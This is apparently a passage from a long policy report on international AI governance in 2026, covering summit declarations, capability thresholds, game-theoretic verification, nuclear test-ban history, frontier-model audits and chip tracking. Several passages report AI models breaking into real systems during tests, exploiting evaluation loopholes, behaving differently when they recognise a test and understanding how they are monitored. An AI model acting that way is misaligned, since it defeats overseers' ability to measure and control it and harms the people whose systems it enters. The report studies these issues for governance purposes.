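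Companies' positions on this question tend to match what they sell. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells access to closed models, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia releases open models and sells chips to people who run them, says open models are good for AI's development and security. Either man could be right, but his support for a position gives negotiators little evidence that it is correct.

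Open-source developers are exempt from the tests but have not gained a say in them. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they were largely absent from the White House preview.

SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has the same difficulty. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside its first round of evaluations, but could come under its standards later if their models reached a capability threshold. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide this. Some critics therefore complain that it would cover too little, and others that it would become a barrier to entry. The founders could answer both groups by letting developers help write the tests whether or not they have to take them, so that an open-source developer could vote on a benchmark years before any of its models reached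 the threshold.

| Rule | What brings a model in | The model in the example above | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A presumption above 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | In | Covered |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Out | Covered |
| US testing framework, as reported | A top score on secret cyber tests | Depends on its score | Exempt |
| SAFA, as planned | A benchmark that SAFA has yet to write | Unknown | Probably outside the first round |

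The Paris Call of November 2026 included open-model developers without settling what their promises mean. Developers that signed it, including Mistral AI, promised to have a way of interrupting their models. Mistral can do that for models running on its own servers, but not for copies other people have downloaded. To deal with open models seriously, the text would have needed a different promise for them, such as more testing before release.

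### "Safety", "action", "impact" and back again

Some people want agreements to concentrate on catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic or AI systems that escape human control, because nobody could compensate the victims afterwards and governments therefore have to act before they have conclusive evidence. Others want agreements to deal first with harms that already have victims, because governments can count these harms, prosecute them and learn from them. They also argue that talk of a distant disaster can let companies look responsible while neglecting people they are hurting now. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint listed some of these present harms in February 2026: AI tools that digitally undress women and girls, new cyberattacks, and suicides that reports have linked to teenagers' use of chatbots.

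The same column traces the dispute through the names of the summits. The Bletchley summit had "Safety" in its title, the Seoul summit dropped the word, and the Paris and New Delhi summits used "Action" and "Impact". Titles are an imperfect guide, though, since companies made their most detailed safety promises in Seoul. The larger break came at the Paris summit in February 2025, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes as a move from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI.

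People who worry about present harms gained little from the change. The dispute over which dangers mattered most had made it easier for governments that wanted to discuss neither present harms nor existential risk to avoid both. According to RUSI, discussion of current harms at the AI Action Summit in Paris was "notably muted", and speakers told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Groups with presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks had to hold them in hotels around the city. Meanwhile, Macron announced €109 billion in private investment for AI in France. The summit's final statement listed six priorities, and "safe" was one of seven adjectives in one of them.

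A year later in New Delhi, the signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, a phrase broad enough for all of them to accept. According to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public.

Safety returned unevenly in 2026, when the G7 leaders addressed children's safety in writing but frontier risk only in conversation. One of the nine declarations they adopted at Évian in June called for a safer digital space for minors. As Tanner and colleagues point out, the declarations did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own reporting scheme for advanced AI developers, although ministers had updated it in May. Pause IA, a French group that wants to halt the training of the most advanced models, found the declarations very disappointing on safety but, according to ChannelNews, thought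 the leaders' meeting with AI executives had put the subject back on the agenda.

The Hugging Face break-in then made the two kinds of danger harder to separate. It was a present harm with an identifiable victim, and also a small case of the loss of control that people in Paris had called science fiction. The leaders did not have to accept a theory about superhuman machines to sign the September call's language about systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access" (quoted in Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

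By November Macron was presenting both sets of dangers together. In an interview he named dangers to children, to democratic security and to national security, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He also said that companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would sign a separate charter accepting the principle of an audit and certification before children could use their models. The Paris Call, which dealt with frontier risks, asked developers only to let independent experts evaluate their systems. If Macron described the charter accurately, companies accepted a stronger principle on harm to children than on catastrophe, possibly because people already agree on what harm to a child looks like.

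The two camps want many of the same measures. The column in Mint proposed that middle powers make access to their markets depend on independent evaluations before AI is used in sensitive fields such as policing, and on public reports of failures and risks. Supporters of the September call also want independent tests and incident reports. One system could serve both camps, as long as somebody decided which harms evaluators must test for.

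### Estimates of extinction

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance above 10%. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* cites both as background to the leaders' call later that month.

The call cited warnings by scientists and executives alongside the incidents, but it asked only for tests and a possible UN institution, not a slowdown. This is a modest response to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. It probably reflects what the leaders could agree on, since a government that accepted the estimate would find it hard to justify asking for so little. Opponents treated the warnings as a reason for suspicion, as Trump and China's foreign ministry had when Amodei urged a slower pace. The day after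 the call's launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Supporters of strict rules can reply that the exact figure hardly matters. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. If Hubinger's estimate were a hundred times too high, the figure would still be 8 million. Sceptics answer that the same multiplication would justify drastic action against any danger to which somebody assigned a small probability, however poor the evidence. They have a point, because these estimates are informed judgments that can't be tested against a record of past extinctions. But the same lack of evidence prevents sceptics from showing that the risk is negligible. The estimates can help put a subject on an agenda, but negotiators can't use them to decide which test a model should have to pass.

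### The blank where the limit should be

According to TVC News, governments and companies agreed in Seoul to define "red lines", or levels of risk that would require action, at the 2025 Paris summit. They did not define any there. The 22 leaders behind the September 2026 call also left their capability thresholds for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times noted, so the institution they proposed would have no agreed point at which to convene governments.

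The Paris Call, which also has no shared limits, prioritized measurement. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the Call's public collection of test results would let readers compare models in a standard format. Signatories also promised to follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

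Limits are hard to write partly because a test score depends heavily on how testers run the test. Suppose a treaty required a developer to stop if its model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks, and the model succeeds at each task one time in ten. If testers allow a single attempt, it scores about 10%, well below the limit. If they allow ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once on about 65% of the tasks (1 − 0.9^10), and the developer has to stop. Ten attempts is the better measure where an attacker can easily try again, as with most software, and one attempt may be better where each failure means losing months of laboratory work. The treaty would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, along with the tools, time and computing power that testers give the model, and many of those details would be out of date within a year.

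Models may also distort their own test results. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. A low score could mean either that a model lacks an ability or that it didn't show it during the test.

In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Drafters of agreements must decide how to handle the same uncertainty. A clause that applies only when a model "can" help a novice would exclude models with unclear test results. Changing the wording to "cannot rule out" would cover those models, but perhaps also many harmless ones. This second wording is safer but more expensive, and further testing cannot settle which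 one a government should prefer.

### Two scientific bodies with limited reach

Governments have set up two bodies to narrow the factual part of these disputes. The first, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and the British AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel for the 2026 edition. The published list includes China but not the United States. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI reviewed a draft, as did civil society groups.

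None of these reviewers could block a sentence in the AI report, because the writers had full discretion over the content. The national nominees gave only technical feedback. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. That process is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to soften the findings, but a government that has approved a sentence can't easily disown it later. Governments don't approve the AI report's text, so they can't soften it this way, but they also aren't committed to its findings. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

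The report deals with disagreement mainly by setting out a range of possibilities. For example, it lists a slowdown, progress at the recent pace and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for AI up to 2030. It uses new forecasting research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make such scenarios more specific. This is honest, but each government can plan for the scenario it prefers. The disclaimer also covers individual contributors, so a dissenting expert can stay on the team, but readers don't learn who disagreed about what.

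The 2026 report took a position on which dangers count by narrowing its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier. It dropped subjects that the 2025 edition had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, while summit hosts were widening their scope. The report describes itself as a complement to broader assessments such as that of the UN's scientific panel, so the dispute over scope has led the two institutions to divide the work.

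The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. The secretary-general proposed 40 candidates after an open call, with no more than two from any country or institution. The Assembly appointed them for three years, to serve as individuals rather than as delegates. This selection process gives poorer countries a larger share of the seats than they would have in a group chosen from leading laboratories. The United States voted against the appointments. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and therefore some of the dangers that worry governments most.

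No major summit declaration has taken a threshold or a definition of a covered model from either body. This is partly because neither is supposed to prescribe policy, so neither offers a limit that a drafter could copy. Summit hosts have not always helped. In Paris, organisers relegated discussion of the newly published 2025 report to a back room. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw's foreword to the 2026 edition highlighted dangerous capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches. That same month, his government hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration recognised the importance of industry-led voluntary measures.

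The Safety Report's influence is easier to see in the later work of the people behind it than in citations. Bengio, who chairs the report, helped to chair the drafting of Europe's code of practice, addressed the Security Council in September and took part in Macron's meeting in November. His organisation LawZero signed the Paris Call, and so did SaferAI, whose Malcolm Murray led a chapter of the report. All the dangers that the Paris Call singles out appear in the report, but they also appear in the Bletchley Declaration and in companies' safety frameworks, so the drafters may not have taken them from the report. Governments that dislike the report's conclusions can use this overlap of roles against it, pointing out that its chair also campaigns for regulation and that Canada is putting $150 million into his research on safer AI.

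### Honest doubt and convenient doubt

Some of the uncertainty is real and would trouble even negotiators who badly wanted an agreement. European and Californian legislators both set out to regulate the most capable models, but their thresholds differed by a factor of ten. Testers looking for dangerous abilities can't be sure that a model's results reflect what it can do. Semafor's *View* defended the White House on these grounds, arguing that people should not suspect it of concealing a mature safety test because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The column compares AI with aircraft in the 1920s, before engineers had learned what to check from decades of crashes and regulation.

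In other cases the uncertainty looks more like an excuse. Sean Cairncross, the American national cyber director, said in August that a regulatory regime for AI would be obsolete within 48 hours. Yet his government had just given its agencies 60 days to decide which models were advanced enough to test. It found a workable definition when it wanted one for a voluntary scheme, and a law could have used the same definition and let officials update it. The Paris summit of 2025 is stronger evidence, because its organisers gave the time to other subjects instead of trying to write red lines and finding the science too weak.

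The same person can have both motives. Huang may sincerely believe that open models improve security while knowing that an exemption suits Nvidia. A party's proposals for dealing with its doubts are more revealing than how strongly it expresses them. Someone who sincerely can't choose between 10^25 and 10^26 can accept a provisional figure with a review date, or name a body to settle the matter. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, which is a good reason to set a review date but not a good reason to leave out the figure.

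The leaders behind the September call could apply this to their own text by publishing provisional thresholds that lapse after a year unless renewed. One threshold could commit governments to meet within a week if two independent teams find that a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. Some of the 22 might refuse to sign such a list, and their reasons would show whether they object to how the danger is measured or to the obligation to meet.

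## Whether rivals can check each other's compliance

A threshold that obliges governments to convene does little good unless each can find out when a rival's model has crossed it. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but slowing down happens mostly inside laboratories, out of public view. A party that slows down while its rival secretly carries on may end up worse off than if neither had promised anything. How much verification rivals need depends on what each would gain by cheating.

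### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two developers, or two governments, each choose whether to slow down or race. Each number is the value of an outcome to the party choosing.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a government if its rival also slows down and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 if the rival slows down and 2 if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing down is therefore better only if p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60% will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and slowing down 2.4, even though it would much prefer that both slow down. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag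 only if all of them stay at their posts, while each is tempted to leave for a hare.

If the 3 is raised to 5, a lead is worth more than a shared slowdown, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A party that races gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both parties therefore race whatever they believe about each other, and each gets 2 when both could have had 4.

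In the stag hunt, information alone can be enough: an inspector who raises each side's confidence from 60% to 80% changes both decisions without any punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning that the rival has slowed down only confirms that racing is the better choice. Inspection helps in that case if the rival will resume racing when it detects cheating. If it detects cheating with probability q, and early enough to recover, the expected payoff from cheating is 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. That is less than the payoff of 4 from keeping the promise once q is above 1/3, so even fairly unreliable inspection could make the promise worth keeping. Inspection would fail if the rival could not make up a secret lead of a few months.

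Landemore and Tang think the race between AI companies is a stag hunt nested inside another one between Washington and Beijing. Katzke and Futerman reached a similar view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which calls the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The opposite view is common among officials, though they seldom put it in these terms. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and anyone who argues that China wins if America slows down is treating a lead as worth at least as much as mutual restraint.

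Dario Amodei of Anthropic is somewhere between the two. His September essay proposed limits agreed among companies in democracies, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments, which he expected to be much harder. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he also defends restrictions on selling chips to China, arguing that they let democracies negotiate safety agreements "from a position of strength". The restrictions make racing less attractive to China, but they may also convince Beijing that Washington wants the lead for itself, which would lower p.

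How much a government values winning the AI race probably depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Winning is worth little if it expects the winner to lose control of its models, but a great deal if it regards that risk as science fiction. Better evidence of danger could therefore make each side willing to slow down if the other does, but the evidence would have to persuade both. If Washington is better off racing whatever Beijing does, Beijing will race too, even if it would have preferred a joint slowdown.

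The choice of forum depends partly on whether rivals face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. A summit with a trusted inspector might be enough for a stag hunt, but a prisoner's dilemma needs someone who can punish cheating. A legislature can punish companies in its jurisdiction, but no legislature has authority over the United States and China, so each would have to rely on its own ability to retaliate.

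### How the test ban lost its underground half

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with nuclear tests. On 1 July 1958, scientists from eight countries, four from each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a possible ban. By 21 August they had agreed on a network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten on ships, with aircraft to collect radioactive debris. The scientists expected the network to detect explosions in the lower atmosphere down to about one kiloton, and to identify most underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that instruments alone would fail to identify between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that were large enough to be a five-kiloton test, so inspectors might have to visit the sites.

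The underground estimates relied heavily on one American explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test. That October the United States set off several more bombs under the Nevada desert, which produced weaker signals than the scientists had predicted. On 5 January 1959 American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the network would identify underground tests only above about 20 kilotons. The Soviet side, which regarded the 1958 report as settled, suspected an excuse. Later that year Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could make a bomb's signal as much as 300 times weaker by setting it off in a huge cavity. In 1966, three years after the treaty, an American experiment in a salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

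Inspections mattered more when the instruments could do less. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. Khrushchev would not go above three. He believed an American negotiator had already indicated that three or four would be enough, but the negotiator denied this.

Suppose 70 suspicious tremors occur in a year, ten of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Seven inspections would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have about a 37% chance. Both are above the 1/3 that makes cheating a bad bet in the example above. If the cheat needs only one test, the chances fall to 10% and 4%, too low to deter much. The dispute was also about trust. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy, and many American senators would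 have rejected a treaty that allowed only three visits.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a nuclear test ban in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check. After less than two weeks of talks in Moscow in July, they signed a treaty on 5 August banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could watch for those tests with its own instruments, so the treaty provided for no inspectors. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but underground tests were still allowed, and the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

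Rivals can easily detect the public release of a new AI product, much as they can detect an atmospheric nuclear test. When Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, he thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals could easily check a promise to do so, but it would not cover training or internal testing, which can also cause harm. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

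### What evaluators get to see

Checking what happens inside a laboratory requires going inside it. Until recently, outside testers mostly queried models remotely. The Future of Life Institute (2025) cites Anthropic's description of external tests run through its API, with settings that stopped the company from storing the testers' queries. Such access protects the test, but it doesn't show whether the company monitors its models or how quickly the next one is improving.

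The summer's break-ins led companies to offer outside evaluators more access. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked the evaluators at METR to review their incidents. Then, on 12 September, Amodei promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators would check whether staff followed safety practices, report incidents and examine whether models were developing unwanted aims during training. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

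Anthropic has gone further towards keeping it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff have had company hardware, a workspace and almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and he wants the number to grow as models become more capable.

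OpenAI's agreements, signed on 16 November, divide the work among four groups, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Group | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
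| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious groups with useful jobs, but none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the first task on Amodei's list. The evaluators also can't read the company's internal messages. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, under which it had promised to hire an outside auditor. It did not mention Altman's pledge.

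Apollo's terms still allow much to stay hidden. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. That right is valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down would want to know what it was.

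Evaluators also depend on employees who aren't afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, engineers who have followed the dispute may well say less to evaluators such as METR.

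### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits on a four-level scale by how far anyone should rely on them. At level 1, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. They take less for granted at level 3 and less still at level 4, where they can rule out significant deception by the company.

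Brundage and colleagues call level 1 the peak of practice in January 2026. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and judge levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Anthropic's October arrangement probably goes beyond what they meant by level 1. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and other evaluators, which would benefit from a bigger market for audits, so their admission that the highest levels are not yet feasible is fairly credible.

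A hospital choosing a chatbot might reasonably accept level 2, but a rival about to give up a lead needs something much closer to level 4, because the company under inspection has a strong motive to deceive it. The finding must also be recent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models, and they want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

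### METR's autumn at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what capable outsiders can do at present. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, and described their review as relatively lightweight. It relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and came before METR's staff had the new access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

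The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could judge whether Anthropic's argument held together and tell the public that the unpublished material was less reassuring, but it could not establish from the company's own report that the facts in it were complete.

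A second project came closer to what a slowdown agreement would need, because it measured the pace of development. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought that much of the speed came from using AI to build AI. It was less sure that the finding extended to messier work, and its researchers disagreed on some points. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had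 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Outsiders have to take much of this on METR's word. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. He is probably right, which means that the competitors with the most reason to inspect the evidence could also put it to the most dangerous use.

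Outside scrutiny can still uncover problems that a company has missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission in August only because they were collecting material for METR. A much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). That might partly reassure a rival, but Anthropic ran the search itself and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

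A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it and so mislead even an evaluator who sees everything, even if the company is honest. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem with bombs. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that models may also understand more about how people monitor them than researchers think.

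### Counting chips across borders

Governments are unlikely to let a rival's experts read their companies' code, so most proposals for how states could check each other focus on computing power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), sorts ten methods into three groups. States can use some methods alone, such as studying satellite images, tracking energy use and chip purchases, and listening to whistleblowers. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the other side's permission. The remaining methods build reporting into the chips.

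Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take roughly 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. With cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly what 30,000 American homes use. A rival state could spot a site of that size under construction by satellite, but couldn't tell from the images whether the chips inside were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer could also spread the work over several smaller sites.

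Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way for rivals to check each other's compliance. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of every training run. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and check that their fingerprints matched the declared runs. If a developer secretly used 1% of the chips at a site, inspectors who sampled 300 of the site's chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one used for the secret run (1 − 0.99^300).

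Sampling chips is the easy part of Shavit's scheme. It works only for chips the inspectors know about, so a hidden data centre would escape it, much as a test in Latter's cavity would have escaped the seismographs. Governments would therefore also have to track chips from the factory onwards. Someone would have to design recording hardware that neither side could tamper with or would suspect of spying. Chips already in use would need new firmware or frequent inspections.

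Limiting compute also has a more basic problem. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace for reasons other than growth in training compute. Inspectors could have confirmed that every declared training run was within an agreed limit and missed the doubling. A compute agreement could still slow the largest projects, and compute is the most practical thing for two hostile governments to count, but they would have to treat the agreement as one limit among several.

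### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China haven't agreed on anything that would need such inspections. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Each side can tell whether the meetings take place and whether the other responds through the channel, but not whether the other is reporting all its incidents.

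Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. What they agreed depends on who is describing it.

| Whose account | What it describes | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are needed | Nothing yet, because Trump gave no details |
| The Chinese government | Both countries should keep AI "always under human control" | Very little without a definition of control |
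| Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Almost nothing from outside |

The first two accounts appear in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent's account appears in Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), which notes that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the promise exists in the form Bessent described, let alone that anyone is keeping it.

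His version would be hard to verify even if both presidents had signed it. A missile looks the same whether an officer spent an hour on the decision or approved a computer's recommendation in two seconds. A rival might be able to tell which happened from records of the decision, but armed forces don't share those with their rivals.

The incident channel is probably the most useful result of the year's talks because it requires little trust. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, six weeks before they signed the test ban treaty, did not depend on either side's restraint. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington admitting the accident could stop Beijing from treating the attack as an act of war. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe the message, but it could check the account against what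 its own engineers had found in the bank's systems.

### Whose findings would a rival believe?

A body that checks compliance needs access, expertise and a reputation for fairness with the party relying on the result. No existing body has all three in the view of both the US and Chinese governments.

| Checker | What it can see | Who is likely to believe it | Who has reason not to |
|---|---|---|---|
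| Auditors chosen by the company | The most, if the company allows it | Customers, investors, perhaps other companies with the same auditor | Foreign governments |
| State institutes | Models that companies hand over, and secret intelligence | Their own government and its allies | Rival governments |
| A UN body | Only what member states permit | Many governments, particularly those outside the race | Washington, which rejects global governance of AI |
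| A citizens' assembly | What experts show it | Some of the public in many countries | Governments that doubt its experts or its independence |

The usual objection to auditors chosen by the company is that the company pays them. This applies less to METR, which is funded by donations and accepts no fees, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In May it published a critical review of an earlier Anthropic report, then an updated review that anticipated changes to the company's text (METR, 2026). But METR's staff come from the same small community as the people they assess. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) emphasises that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei's. The article is partisan and offers no evidence that METR has skewed a finding, but it does show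 that some Americans distrust METR, and an official in Beijing would have further reasons to do so.

Between American companies, METR's position is more promising. Early in 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, redactions left out little that mattered to its conclusions. An evaluator working inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping to an agreed pace, without revealing anyone's methods. That might be enough if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. The companies would have to give the evaluator comparable access, which OpenAI's November terms don't provide.

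State institutes can see secret intelligence that a charity can't, and they don't need a developer's money. Their weakness is that each works for one of the rival governments. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced its new testing agreements in May, it disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older ones to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). A Chinese official would hardly accept the agency's assurance that American laboratories had slowed down, nor would an American official accept a similar assurance from a Chinese institute.

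The United Nations looks more neutral, at least from Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the UN. Contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Western universities, so the idea has some support outside government. The UN already has a model in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can visit nuclear sites in rival countries because those countries signed agreements letting them in. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no right to carry out inspections, and the American government opposes creating a body with that right.

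The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose as a witness would depend on the same evaluators, so a government that distrusted METR would have little reason to believe the assembly.

Rivals have sometimes checked each other's compliance through a joint inspection body. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, set up a shared agency in 1991. Its inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, so neither country has to trust a third party. American and Chinese evaluators could start with something much less sensitive. Both can download the same Chinese open model, run the same tests for cyber and biological risks, and compare their scores. Neither government would have to give the other access to a laboratory, and each would learn whether the other's testers measure danger in the same way.
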